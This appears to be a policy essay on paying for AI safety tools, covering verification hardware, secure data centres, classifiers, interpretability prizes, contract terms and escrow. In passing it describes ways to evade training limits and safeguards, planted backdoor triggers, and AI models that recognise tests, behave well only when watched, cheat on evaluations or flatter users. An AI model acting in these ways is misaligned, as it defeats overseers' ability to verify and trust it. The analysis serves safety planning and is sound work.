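These decisions suggest that a developer will sometimes accept delay despite competition. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models without being paid to stop. But its reasons were unusually strong. Its models had already attacked another company, and its own safety framework required it to slow Astra's development. In terms of the adoption condition above, OpenAI faced a high chance of another incident and a large loss if one occurred, so the pauses don't show that it would accept the same delay to prevent a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

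OpenAI also limited what it gave up by continuing smaller training runs and work on customer products during the August restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic said its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. At least one strong rival therefore kept going, which makes OpenAI's decision a greater sacrifice, and more impressive, than an industry-wide pause would have been.

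Even so, a few weeks is far less than some researchers think safety might require. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies going from systems that automate programming to systems that surpass the best human experts. In the model, the companies take 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

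In Gan's scenario, racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing for safety, instead of 5%, would lower this to 54%, while the common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. If these estimates are even roughly right, paying for more safety work would reduce the risk much less than getting companies to slow down together.

The numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from another group's worked example, and Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that the companies choose the racing speed he assumed. His finding that rivalry explains most of their reluctance to wait therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed. The comparison between safety work and delay also depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody knows.

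Unfinished security work, rather than a lack of money, seems to have kept OpenAI's training on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the company had to isolate untrusted code, restrict network access and expand its monitoring. On August 18, OpenAI said that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to the more secure environments. A funder could not have given the company more time in August, but it could have paid years earlier for secure training environments that developers could install quickly. These might have shortened the pause if they had worked with OpenAI's own systems.

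## Which AI safety tools could be specified and tested in advance

A funder that wanted to pay in advance for secure training environments would have to define "secure" and say how somebody would check it. Clancy and colleagues recommend that, before choosing how to pay for an innovation, a funder ask whether it can describe the problem, whether it can specify a solution well enough for somebody to verify one, and whether it can tell beforehand who is most likely to succeed.

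A funder that cannot describe the problem has to let others choose what to work on. If it knows who the best researchers are, it can give them open-ended grants or hire them. If it doesn't, it can only support the field in general, for example by training people or offering tax credits for research.

Other funders can describe the problem but not the solution. If they know which teams are best, they can sign research contracts with them, set up joint ventures, or run a programme like DARPA's, whose managers steer a group of projects. If not, they can offer a prize for the best entry, because judges can rank entries even if nobody could predict how good the winner would be.

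If the funder can specify the solution but cannot pick a team, it can use an advance market commitment, a subsidy per unit or a prize for reaching a fixed target. It can also pay for milestones. After legal and procurement trouble ended its contract with Kistler Aerospace to resupply the International Space Station, NASA held an open competition and paid companies fixed amounts for reaching set stages, which helped SpaceX enter the market. When all three answers are yes, the funder can also use purchase contracts, project grants and loans. Clancy and colleagues presume that these will be more efficient, because they use everything the funder knows.

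Whether an AI safety tool can be specified and tested in advance is a matter of degree. Most tools have some features that a contract can specify and others that it can't, so a funder may want to use pull funding for only part of a tool.

### Verification hardware

In *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney (2026) argues that compute verification is probably the best use of prizes and purchase commitments in AI safety. Compute verification gives outsiders evidence of what the chips in a data centre are doing. For example, a government that agreed to stop training larger AI models would want to know that its rivals had stopped too. Delaney is confident that verification equipment would be useful and thinks a funder could specify it in great technical detail.

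Delaney's main example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay creating superintelligence until 2040. The group has argued for retrofitting data centres so they can run AI models but not train them. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of the devices needed for this, or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets.

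One such device would limit traffic between computers. Computers that train a model together must keep exchanging large sets of corrections to it, whereas computers that only run the model can each answer users separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with two AI chips each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte a second between the servers, while running a model sent about 10 kilobytes a second, or 100,000 times less. They propose a limit of about 1 megabyte a second. Image generation came closest to that limit, peaking at 700 kilobytes a second.

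The limit would slow a large model's training enormously. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a training step normally takes around 10 seconds and requires each server to send about 1.34 terabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending that much would take 15 and a half days (own arithmetic, as are the other transfer times and slowdowns in this section).

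A cheating operator could make its servers exchange corrections less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each server trains alone for many steps before comparing results with the others. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the interval at 500 steps, total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. They conclude that the limit still works against DiLoCo. The DeepSeek figures support this, since the 500 steps would take about 83 minutes and the exchange 15 and a half days, making training about 270 times slower. But if somebody also found a way to compress each exchange a hundredfold, training would take less than four times as long as normal.

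A contract should therefore specify both the traffic limit and how much the device must slow training under the best known method. Some other measures are even easier to evade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a low feasibility rating to identifying training by the number of chips working on one job, because an operator could split a large job into small ones that look innocent.

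A second kind of device records traffic without limiting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting one on every connection between the data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of all the data passing through it, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. An auditor would receive only the hashes, but could later demand the data behind a random sample of them and have a secure facility check those data against the operator's account.

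The sampling is easy to specify. If an operator misreports a fraction p of its records, k random checks will catch at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, an auditor has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. If the operator misreports 0.01%, the auditor needs 32,000 checks for the same chance.

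Getting the wording right is harder. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* points out that "hashing all network traffic" could mean fingerprinting whole packets, packets without some of their outer layers, only their contents, or messages reassembled from many packets. A supplier and a funder could sincerely disagree about which of these the contract required.

An auditor might demand that an operator erase a system's memory, so that the operator cannot store the results of secret training. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that a full wipe would take about 24 hours on one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, mainly because the disks are slow. Leaving out the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes. A contract that requires a wipe of "all memory" would interrupt the operator's work for about a day each time, but exempting disks would leave an obvious place to hide the results.

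Protection against tampering is the least certain part. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a tamper-evident enclosure as future work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for a verification system, doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee protection against a highly capable attacker, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests keeping the recording device simple enough for people to inspect its logic physically. A funder could reasonably ask for a device that withstands a list of attacks while under guard, but not for a tamper-proof one.

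Delaney's case is convincing on specification, but that doesn't mean a funder should begin with a prize. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. At that price, it would be simpler to give grants to two or three teams. Pull funding would be more useful afterwards, when somebody has to manufacture thousands of devices without knowing whether anyone will buy them. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), verifying activity in data centres could be possible within a few years if people make a serious effort to build and install the hardware. That would make it a technologically close target.

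Chips in data centres can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and show what code is running in a protected area, according to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. This may be enough for a customer who trusts the manufacturer. But a rival government probably wouldn't trust the manufacturer, which is why Cankaya and colleagues avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust.

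### Data centres that resist theft

In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, Kraprayoon (2025) proposes that the US government use advance market commitments for AI research areas with clear technical milestones, such as secure environments for large training runs. Kraprayoon argues that protecting AI systems from hostile states will probably take years of research, and that companies may fail to coordinate on it without a clear sign of demand.

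Part of this target is easy to measure, because a tester can check whether a device enforces a limit on how fast data is copied over a network. Such a limit would slow a thief who wants to copy a model, because the thief has to move its weights, the numbers that training produced, which take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Copying 1 terabyte of weights would take about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second and almost 32 years at 1 kilobyte a second.

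A thief might also bribe an engineer or walk out with a disk. To test a whole data centre, a funder could hire expert attackers and give them a budget and several months to break in. If they fail, that shows only that this team could not break in with that budget, and a state with a hundred times as much money might still succeed. The supplier could also concentrate its defences on the routes the team was most likely to try.

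An open contest is also a poor fit here because contestants would need to know details that a secure data centre keeps secret. Clancy and colleagues recommend vetted contractors, government laboratories or joint ventures for sensitive work. A funder could still offer a purchase commitment for components that any company can build, such as a device that limits outgoing traffic, and use ordinary contracts to protect the building and its staff.

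### Formally verified software

Software is formally verified when somebody has written a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. A computer can check the proof, so judging takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. This makes formal verification perhaps the most clear-cut target for a prize.

The weakness of such a prize is that its specification may leave out something the funder needs. Suppose a funder offers a prize for a program that sorts a list of numbers, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would qualify. The funder also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input, and that the program run fast enough to be useful. Real specifications are much longer, and a mistake in one may be just as damaging and harder to spot. It would therefore be worth paying experts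 to look for flaws in the specification before announcing the prize.

A prize could cover the code that computes hashes in a verification device, or the program that keeps an AI agent off the internet. Nobody has a mathematical definition of helping someone build a weapon, so a prize could not cover the claim that a language model will never do it.

### Misuse classifiers

A funder could base a specification for misuse classifiers on Anthropic's recent ones. The specification might require that a classifier add no more than 1% to the cost of running a model, refuse no more than 0.05% of ordinary requests, and allow fewer than five serious failures per million attempts to misuse the model.

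The last requirement would be expensive to test. Even if attempts were independent, testers would need about 600,000 without a serious failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below five per million (own arithmetic). Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts. In practice, attempts are not independent, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly and tell others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites a competition that found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. A low failure rate in one year's tests may therefore be a poor guide to the failure rate against the next year's attackers.

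The answer to the third question also counts against a prize. The companies that own a model are best placed to build a classifier for it, and they are already paying to make these tools cheaper. Delaney suggests a related target, in which entrants would use a weak AI model to supervise a stronger one deliberately trained to misbehave. They would have to catch a minimum share of the stronger model's harmful actions using a fixed amount of computing. Outsiders could enter because the organisers could give every team the same misbehaving model.

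### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI model. Delaney thinks some interpretability problems suit prizes, and mentions a $50,000 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Entrants had to find a hidden trigger that changed a model's behaviour. Judging was easy because the organisers had planted the trigger themselves.

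A larger contest could offer 20 models, secretly tamper with ten, and ask entrants to identify all ten. An entrant who knew only that ten had been tampered with and guessed at random would be right about once in 185,000 tries (own arithmetic). But entrants might find the planted triggers by feeding each model millions of inputs, without learning anything about how it works inside. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than harmful goals that a model picked up in ordinary training, so a winning tool could still miss those goals, which are the most important problem.

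Delaney also warns that research methods go out of fashion. Sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, have become less popular, and a prize for improving them could have become irrelevant within a year. An interpretability prize should therefore specify what the winner must discover and leave the method open. Small prizes that the organisers redesign every year or so would be safer than one large prize.

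### Alignment

Delaney is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it. A funder could require that a model never deceive its users or exceed its authority in, say, 10,000 secret test scenarios. But the Singapore report says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful behaviour, and that the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. OpenAI's tests reportedly missed the excessive flattery of its GPT-4o model in April 2025, so a contract based on those tests would have paid for a model that went on to encourage unhealthy behaviour in some users.

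Clancy and colleagues' framework suggests funding alignment work through research contracts and managed programmes when the funder knows good teams, and through prizes for the best entry when it doesn't. The table gives an example specification, with illustrative numbers, for each of the six targets.

| Target | Example specification | Test | Likely way to game it | Suitable funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
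| Verification hardware | Slows training at least 100-fold and running a model by at most 2% | Trial workloads, then attacks on the device | Training methods that need less traffic | Grants for prototypes, then an AMC |
| Data centres secure against theft | Copying the weights over the network takes at least 10 years | Measured traffic, then an attack by experts | Strengthening only the routes that testers will try | AMC for components, contracts for the whole site |
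| Formally verified software | Machine-checked proof that a named program has a stated property | Automatic proof checker | Exploiting a gap in the stated property | Fixed prize |
| Misuse classifiers | At most 1% extra computation, 0.05% refusals and five failures per million attacks | Secret prompts and paid attackers | Training on prompts like those in the test | Contracts with developers; prizes for supervising a shared model |
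| Interpretability tools | Identifies the ten altered models among 20 | Comparison with the organisers' records | Searching for triggers without understanding the model | Small, repeated prizes |
| Alignment | No deception in 10,000 secret scenarios | Observed behaviour | Behaving well only during tests | Grants and managed research; perhaps prizes judged by experts |

### Expert judges and valuations

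When nobody can write a test, a funder can ask experts to decide. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, to be paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high confidence that someone had solved it. He doesn't recommend relying on it, because he expects progress to come in many small improvements. He also considers annual prizes for the best safety papers, possibly open only to researchers outside the leading AI companies, who would probably care more about the money.

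A comment under Delaney's post proposes a prize that needs even less specification. Ten juries would judge each of ten years, the first meeting one year later and the last ten years later. Each jury would award $10 million to whoever it decided had done most to make things go well in the year it was judging, for a total of $1 billion. The later juries would know which early successes had lasted. But researchers who need income now could hardly plan around what a jury might think of their work ten years later.

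Expert judging takes a lot of time from people who could be doing research. Delaney also points out that entrants may learn what the judges like and try to look good instead of doing good work. This problem gets worse as the prize grows and would probably favour well-known researchers, who are more likely to know the judges' tastes.

Delaney hopes that advanced AI will eventually help to judge entries, and that a prize fund could more than double in value before it is paid out. That growth is a smaller advantage than it looks because, as another commenter notes, if entrants could also double their own money in a year, a £2 million prize next year would be worth only £1 million to them today.

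Experts could instead put a value on each outcome before the work starts, for example by dividing an imaginary budget among a list of goals. This would help a funder decide how much to offer for a verification device compared with an interpretability tool. But if experts valued "a reliable method for detecting deception" at $500 million, the funder would still need a way to tell whether anybody had produced one and earned the money.

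### When a good score means little

An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, whereas a vaccine works the same way in a trial as outside one. The Singapore report describes AI systems that recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not provide reliable evidence about its alignment. If payment depended on such a test, the funder might buy a model that behaves well mainly during tests.

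This is a serious problem for alignment but a much smaller one for hardware or mathematical proofs, which is another reason to begin with tools outside the model. The report suggests removing clues that a test is under way and watching for suspicious behaviour during it, but both may become less effective as models improve.

Suppliers can also spoil a test. If they know roughly what it contains, they will train their tools on similar examples, and scores will rise faster than real performance. The gap can be as large as it was for the Gemini probe that caught most harmful requests in a familiar format but missed most in a new one.

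Secret test questions would reduce this problem. The Singapore report describes a double-blind arrangement in which testers cannot directly read a model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the testers run. But secrecy can damage trust, as the dispute over the minimum score in XPRIZE's meat-substitute contest showed. A funder should publish the method and the pass mark at the start, keep only the individual questions secret, and show them to the supplier after the decision.

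Tests can also stop being useful, as the hacking benchmark Cybench largely did in about two years. The pneumococcal vaccine contracts ran for ten years, and an AI benchmark probably wouldn't stay useful for that long. A funder could update the test every year, but suppliers would then be investing without knowing what they had to achieve. Shorter contracts with smaller payments would limit the risk for both the funder and suppliers.

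Even a careful test can produce a disputed score. In June 2026 METR estimated how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. If a contract had set a threshold of 100 hours, payment would have depended on that choice. No prize was tied to METR's estimate, but with millions of dollars at stake, each side would have argued for the scoring rule that suited it. A contract therefore has to specify in advance how cheating will be scored.

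### Giving the problem to AI researchers

Another objection to prizes is that if a computer can score every attempt, a funder might do better to pay for computing time and let AI systems work on the problem. AI companies are exploring this, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers.

The objection is strongest for formal proofs and classifiers, because an AI system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each score. Suppose a funder offers $2 million for a proof that an AI system could find with $50,000 of computing. Somebody would probably claim the prize that way, and the funder would have paid 40 times what the proof cost to find. Under the sizing formula used earlier for the cattle vaccine, if the cost of an attempt falls by 90% and its chance of success stays the same, the necessary reward also falls by 90%. A prize announced a few years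 too early could therefore be far too generous.

Defenders of prizes can reply that prizes are meant for problems with a clear end point and no known method. AI systems do well when each attempt can improve slightly on the last, but they can't learn from the score if every attempt gets zero until somebody has the right idea. This reply is persuasive for now, but it would no longer hold if AI systems became good at finding such ideas, which could happen before a five-year prize pays out.

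This objection applies less to verification hardware, since somebody still has to run a factory and install the devices. Using AI systems as researchers also doesn't fix a badly written test, because they may exploit its mistakes as human entrants would, possibly faster. Before announcing a prize, a sensible funder would spend a few weeks and a modest computing budget having AI systems attempt the problem, and then offer money only for what they could not do.

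### A sample term sheet

The terms below are for a device that limits traffic in and out of a rack of AI chips, so that an operator can run models on the rack but can't usefully combine it with other racks to train them. The numbers are illustrative. The contract would begin after grants had produced a working prototype.

| Term | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Performance | Limits each 72-chip rack to an average of 2 megabytes a second over five minutes. Slows agreed workloads that only run models by at most 2%. Makes a reference training run at least 100 times slower under any method published before the contract date. |
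| Loading | Allows faster transfers only for models on an approved list. |
| False alarms | At most one per million five-minute readings. |
| Tamper test | Three outside teams each receive ten devices, $1 million and 90 days. The device passes if no team gets past the limit without leaving signs that a guard, camera or inspector would notice. |
| Price cap | $30,000 per device, of which the buyer pays $10,000 and the fund adds $20,000. Suppliers must sell later devices for $10,000 or less. |
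| Quantity | 5,000 devices over two years with the top-up, and up to 20,000 more at the tail price. A supplier that can make one fifth of the yearly target can collect at most one fifth of the fund. |
| Independent tester | A laboratory that neither sells such devices nor operates AI data centres. It publishes its methods and pass marks at the start and reports within 60 days of receiving a device. |

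The top-ups would cost $100 million if suppliers sold all 5,000 devices, enough for 360,000 chips. If a rack costs $4 million, a $30,000 device adds 0.75% to the cost. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that commercial and political acceptance will depend on keeping the extra cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%.

The limit is higher than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's because, by their estimate, a busy 72-chip rack could need about 1.4 megabytes a second just to run a model. At 2 megabytes a second, training DeepSeek-R1 with DiLoCo would be about 135 times slower than normal. That passes, but a new method that shrank each exchange by slightly more than a quarter would bring the figure below 100. The term sheet therefore counts only methods published before the contract date, so a supplier cannot lose its payment over a later discovery by someone else. The funder bears that risk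 and could end up with 5,000 devices that are no longer effective. Buying from several suppliers would not help, since the same discovery would defeat all their devices. Clancy and colleagues give a general warning about this kind of shared weakness.

Loading a model needs its own rule because one the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take almost eight days to load at the normal limit. But a faster route would let an operator bring in newly trained weights, so the device must accept only approved models. The wider system in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* is partly meant to check this.

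Even rare false alarms would matter. With one reading every five minutes, 5,000 devices would produce 1.44 million readings a day, so one false alarm per million readings would mean about ten a week (own arithmetic). *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that if governments treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse, and if they dismiss alarms as faults, they can miss real cheating. Before installing anything, the parties would have to agree on how to investigate an alarm.

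The same draft warns that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment, so a single tamper test before purchase is not enough. The laboratory should repeat the test every year on devices taken from working data centres.

The buyer should be a government that relies on the device to check somebody else. In the vaccine model, the user's co-payment protects the funder from paying for a useless product. A data centre operator's co-payment would not, because an operator that wants to cheat would prefer the weakest device that passes. But governments have little reason to buy the devices until they have an agreement to verify. A manufacturer that doubts there will be one may not build the factory even for a $20,000 top-up, so the fund might have to buy the first few hundred devices outright.

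## Paying for software, keeping the promise and finishing in time

The traffic limiter in that term sheet is a physical device, so a fund can pay for each one delivered, much as the pneumococcal scheme paid for each dose. Most AI safety tools are software. Developing a monitor may cost millions of dollars, but each extra copy costs almost nothing. One supplier can serve every AI developer from the first day, so a rule that ties money to factory capacity serves no purpose for software.

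Paying for each use also invites cheating. Suppose a fund pays one cent for every conversation a monitor checks, and a check costs a tenth of a cent in computing. A supplier and a friendly customer could run a billion checks on meaningless text for $1 million and collect $10 million. The fund should pay for something harder to fake, such as the number of AI developers that have installed the monitor and kept it running for a year.

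### Top-ups, open release and buyouts

Suppose a monitor costs $40 million to develop and ten AI developers could use it. The monitor is worth $10 million to the first, $9 million to the second and so on down to $1 million for the tenth, or $55 million in all. A supplier that charges everyone the same price can earn at most $30 million, for example by selling to six developers at $5 million each. It would lose $10 million, so it doesn't develop the monitor.

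A funder could pay a top-up for each developer that installs the monitor. It could instead pay a lump sum once the monitor passes a test and the supplier publishes the code for anyone to use. Or it could buy the rights and decide who may use the monitor and at what price. The table compares these contracts (own calculations, here and throughout this section).

| Contract | Supplier receives | Each user pays | Developers using it | Net cost to funder |
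|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, as it never starts | – | 0 | – |
| Top-up of $3 million, no price cap | $49 million | $4 million | 7 | $21 million |
| Top-up of $3 million, price cap of $1 million | $40 million | $1 million | 10 | $30 million |
| Lump sum for open release | $40 million | Nothing | 10 | $40 million |
| Buyout, then licences at $1 million | $40 million | $1 million | 10 | $30 million |

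The top-up without a price cap costs the funder least, but the supplier earns $9 million more than it needs and three developers go without the monitor. Those three may be small companies with little to spend on safety, whose models could still do a lot of harm. With a cap, they would get the monitor too, and the funder would pay another $9 million.

Open release costs the funder most because users contribute nothing. But nobody has to count installations, and a university or a company founded next year can use the monitor for free. However, the supplier collects $40 million even if no developer ever runs it. Under the capped top-up, a supplier that finds only four customers receives $16 million and loses $24 million. The supplier therefore has a strong incentive to make the monitor easy to install, but a few customers' decisions could ruin the company. A funder could split the risk with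 the supplier by paying $20 million on release and $2 million for each developer that runs the monitor for a year.

A buyout makes sense when open release would be dangerous. Software that finds ways past a model's safeguards would be as useful to attackers as to defenders, so the funder may want to license it only to approved users. But the hold-up problem returns unless the funder fixes the price, or a formula for it, in advance. Once the tool exists, the supplier would accept anything above the $30 million it could earn by selling licences, and a supplier that expects to be offered little more than that won't spend $40 million building it.

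Michael Kremer suggested such a formula for patents in 1998. Companies would bid for a patent, and the government would pay the inventor the market value shown by the auction plus a markup. It would then release most patents to the public but sell a few to the top bidder, so that companies had a reason to bid what they thought a patent was worth. In the example, bids of $30 million and a markup of one third would give the supplier its $40 million. But the method needs several serious bidders, and an AI safety tool may not attract enough.

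Whichever contract the funder chooses, somebody has to maintain the software. Unlike a vaccine formula, which can stay the same for a decade, a monitor may need retraining for each new model. The vaccine contract required the supplier to keep selling at the tail price after the top-ups ended. A software contract could instead require several years of maintenance and withhold the last instalment until the end.

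### A handful of buyers

A supplier of these tools might have only five or six important customers. Each can bargain hard once the supplier has spent its money, and each employs engineers who could build something similar. If a developer could build its own monitor for $3 million, it wouldn't pay an outsider more than that, even if the monitor were worth $10 million to it. If all ten developers in the example could do this, the most the supplier could earn without a subsidy would fall from $30 million to $24 million.

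A price fixed in advance protects the supplier against hard bargaining but not against a refusal to buy. A supplier may need access to a model's internal workings to fit a monitor to it, which only the developer can grant. The developer might refuse for a good reason, such as the added risk of theft from each outsider with access, or for a less defensible one, such as not wanting a detailed record of its model's failures.

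The funder should therefore approach the main developers before any supplier starts work. The developers could agree to give qualified suppliers access to a test version of a model, and to run any passing tool for a stated period. If none of them will sign, the funder learns before spending much that the tool has no market. If some do, the funder could still promise the supplier a minimum payment in case those developers back out, much as UNICEF guaranteed a small part of the vaccine orders.

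### Developers as funders and judges

Developers could also provide the money themselves, as Frontier's members do for carbon removal. Suppose a tool costs $24 million and would be worth $10 million to each of three developers. None would pay for it alone, but all three would gain if they paid $8 million each. But if the supplier will publish the code, each would rather let the other two pay. A pledge that takes effect only when all three have signed removes that temptation, because a company that refuses to sign gets no tool.

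AI companies have already pooled money for alignment research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers, and a public body runs the fund. But buyers who act together can push the price down even harder and may draw scrutiny from competition authorities. Setting the price before the work begins would help with both problems.

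The companies also have an interest in the result. If they write the specification, they could choose a test that their own models already pass. If they judge the entries, they could reject a tool that exposes a weakness in a model they are about to sell.

Delaney similarly worries that some researchers may not want to accept money from AI companies' staff. He suggests that employees endow a major prize with clear criteria and leave the judging to independent outsiders. He expects this to reduce the worry about reputation without removing it. He doesn't discuss the financial conflict of interest. If an employee endows a prize with shares in her company and the winning tool shows that the company's main model is unsafe, the shares may fall. Judges who hope for a job at the company or access to its models have a weaker version of the same conflict. It would be safer for donors to give cash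 irrevocably and let somebody else appoint the judges.

The FTX Future Fund, the foundation backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried another safeguard in 2022. It offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI, and it judged the entries itself. Beckstead, who announced the contest, accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars in the field would admit a mistake. The fund therefore planned to have a panel of forecasters with strong records review some of the most popular entries and identify any that should have won a prize but didn't. This was a sensible check on biased judging, and an AI safety prize could copy it, but it offered no protection when the fund lost its money.

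### The unpaid Future Fund prize

The AI Worldview Prize opened in September 2022 with awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million. The fund estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control to AI, with disastrous results, if somebody developed human-level AI by 2070. Anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and larger changes would earn more. It also set thresholds for changes to its estimates of when such AI would arrive.

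Entries were due by December 23, but FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, seven weeks after the announcement. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead told entrants, in a personal capacity, that payment seemed "very unlikely". He encouraged them to save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

The entrants lost some weeks of writing and could send the same essay elsewhere. A company that had spent three years developing a tool for one funder would be in a much worse position. A stricter contract would not have helped much, since at best the winners would have had to wait with FTX's other creditors. The promise depended on one company's finances, which neither the judges nor the entrants could control.

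Even modest doubt about payment means a funder must offer a larger prize. If entrants think there is a one in five chance that they will never be paid, the funder must offer $12.5 million to attract them as strongly as a guaranteed $10 million would. Delaney therefore recommends running prizes through a reputable organisation with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

### Escrow and an AMC bank

The usual remedy is escrow. The funder gives the money to an independent holder, who pays the supplier when a named tester certifies the product, or returns the money if nobody has succeeded by an agreed date. The funder can then change its mind or go bankrupt without affecting the reward, provided the transfer was irrevocable and the money is legally separate from the funder's assets. Escrow doesn't protect a supplier against an unfair test, so the choice of tester matters just as much.

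In the vaccine pilot, the World Bank held the donors' money in trust and managed the finances. It also agreed to cover the shortfall if a donor failed to pay on time. Manufacturers therefore did not have to guess whether the Italian or Russian government would honour its pledge ten years later.

An AI safety fund probably could not rely on the World Bank, whose job is to help poorer countries develop. CGD notes that many pull schemes either fall outside a development bank's mandate or are too small to justify their own trust fund. It proposes a standing institution, "the AMC bank", to draw up standard contracts, arrange independent testing, make payments and give suppliers confidence that long-term promises will be kept.

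The proposal comes from the director of the Market Shaping Accelerator, who is looking for donors and so has an interest in it. Her argument is still good. Each new scheme has to find its own lawyers, testers and trustees, and a shared institution would spread that cost. But nobody has yet agreed to host the bank, and CGD says building it will take time. Its list of pull schemes ready for funding, worth $10 billion to $12 billion, covers health and climate but includes nothing for AI safety. For now, a funder of AI safety tools would have to arrange its own escrow.

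### Whether paying later is cheaper

Escrow has a cost too, because the money usually sits in safe assets that earn little. This weakens Delaney's argument that a prize fund could more than double in value before it pays out.

Whether such growth saves the funder anything depends on two rates. Suppose an entrant needs a reward worth V today and will receive it in n years. If the entrant discounts future money at a yearly rate of d and the funder's assets grow at a rate of g, the funder has to set aside

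V × ((1 + d) / (1 + g))^n.

If a reward is to be worth $10 million today to an entrant who discounts at 15% a year and must wait three years for it, the prize has to be about $15.2 million. A funder whose assets also grow at 15% must set aside $10 million now, so it gains nothing by waiting, which was the objection raised under Delaney's post. If its assets grow at 40%, it needs to set aside only $5.5 million. If it holds the money in an escrow account earning 2%, it needs $14.3 million.

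Delaney's argument is therefore strongest when the donor holds fast-rising AI shares and the entrants, such as university researchers, can't buy them. It is weaker for entrants who would otherwise work at an AI company and be paid partly in its shares, and for start-ups, whose investors often want returns far above 15%. In the Center for Global Development's cattle vaccine example, the difference in rates hurts the funder, because firms discount future payments at 8% while the escrow earns 2%.

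A funder can't easily have both fast growth and a believable promise. To earn 40%, it has to keep the money in the kind of volatile asset that made the Future Fund's promise worthless. As a compromise, the funder could put shares worth twice the prize into escrow, with instructions to sell them if their value falls close to that of the prize. The funder would keep the gains, and entrants would lose out only if the shares fell too quickly for the escrow agent to sell them.

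### Slow contracts and fast models

The vaccine commitment took five years to go from its working group's report to the first supply contracts, and three of those years came after the donors had pledged the money. Frontier signed its first offtake agreement about a year after its launch, but after four and a half years suppliers had delivered only 5% of the tons.

AI safety tools can become cheap or obsolete in less time than that. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of its misuse classifiers from about 24% to 1% in roughly a year, and the hacking benchmark Cybench lost most of its usefulness in about two. If a funder had pledged money for a cheaper classifier and taken three years to sign a contract, as the vaccine donors did, Anthropic would have built one before the contract was signed.

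Governments can act much faster in an emergency. The United States signed its vaccine deal with Pfizer in July 2020, about four months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. It was buying for its own population, whereas six donors had to agree on the pneumococcal scheme. If two governments suddenly agreed to limit AI training, they might order verification devices just as quickly, provided someone had already written the specification and tested a prototype.

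Shorter contracts would also help. The funder could require the tool to work on whichever models are in use on the delivery date, so that the funder never pays to protect a model nobody runs any more. The supplier would then bear the risk of unforeseeable changes in models, and would want a larger reward. Alternatively, the funder could keep the right to cancel if it reimburses the supplier's documented costs up to a limit. That would make the contract partly push funding, which may be worth accepting for the flexibility in a field that changes so quickly.

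### Britain's commitment to buy AI chips

The UK government has started to use pull funding for AI, but for capability rather than safety. In *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal*, Narayan (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the government would be a "first customer" for promising British chip companies. It would spend up to £100 million on AI chips for public supercomputers once companies reached a performance benchmark, subject to due diligence.

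The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) later raised the sum. Its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £150 million for new high-performance chips for inference (running trained AI models). Another £250 million will follow for other specialised hardware, and all of it will go into a £750 million supercomputer. The Center for Global Development reports that the UK has announced a similar commitment for low-carbon concrete.

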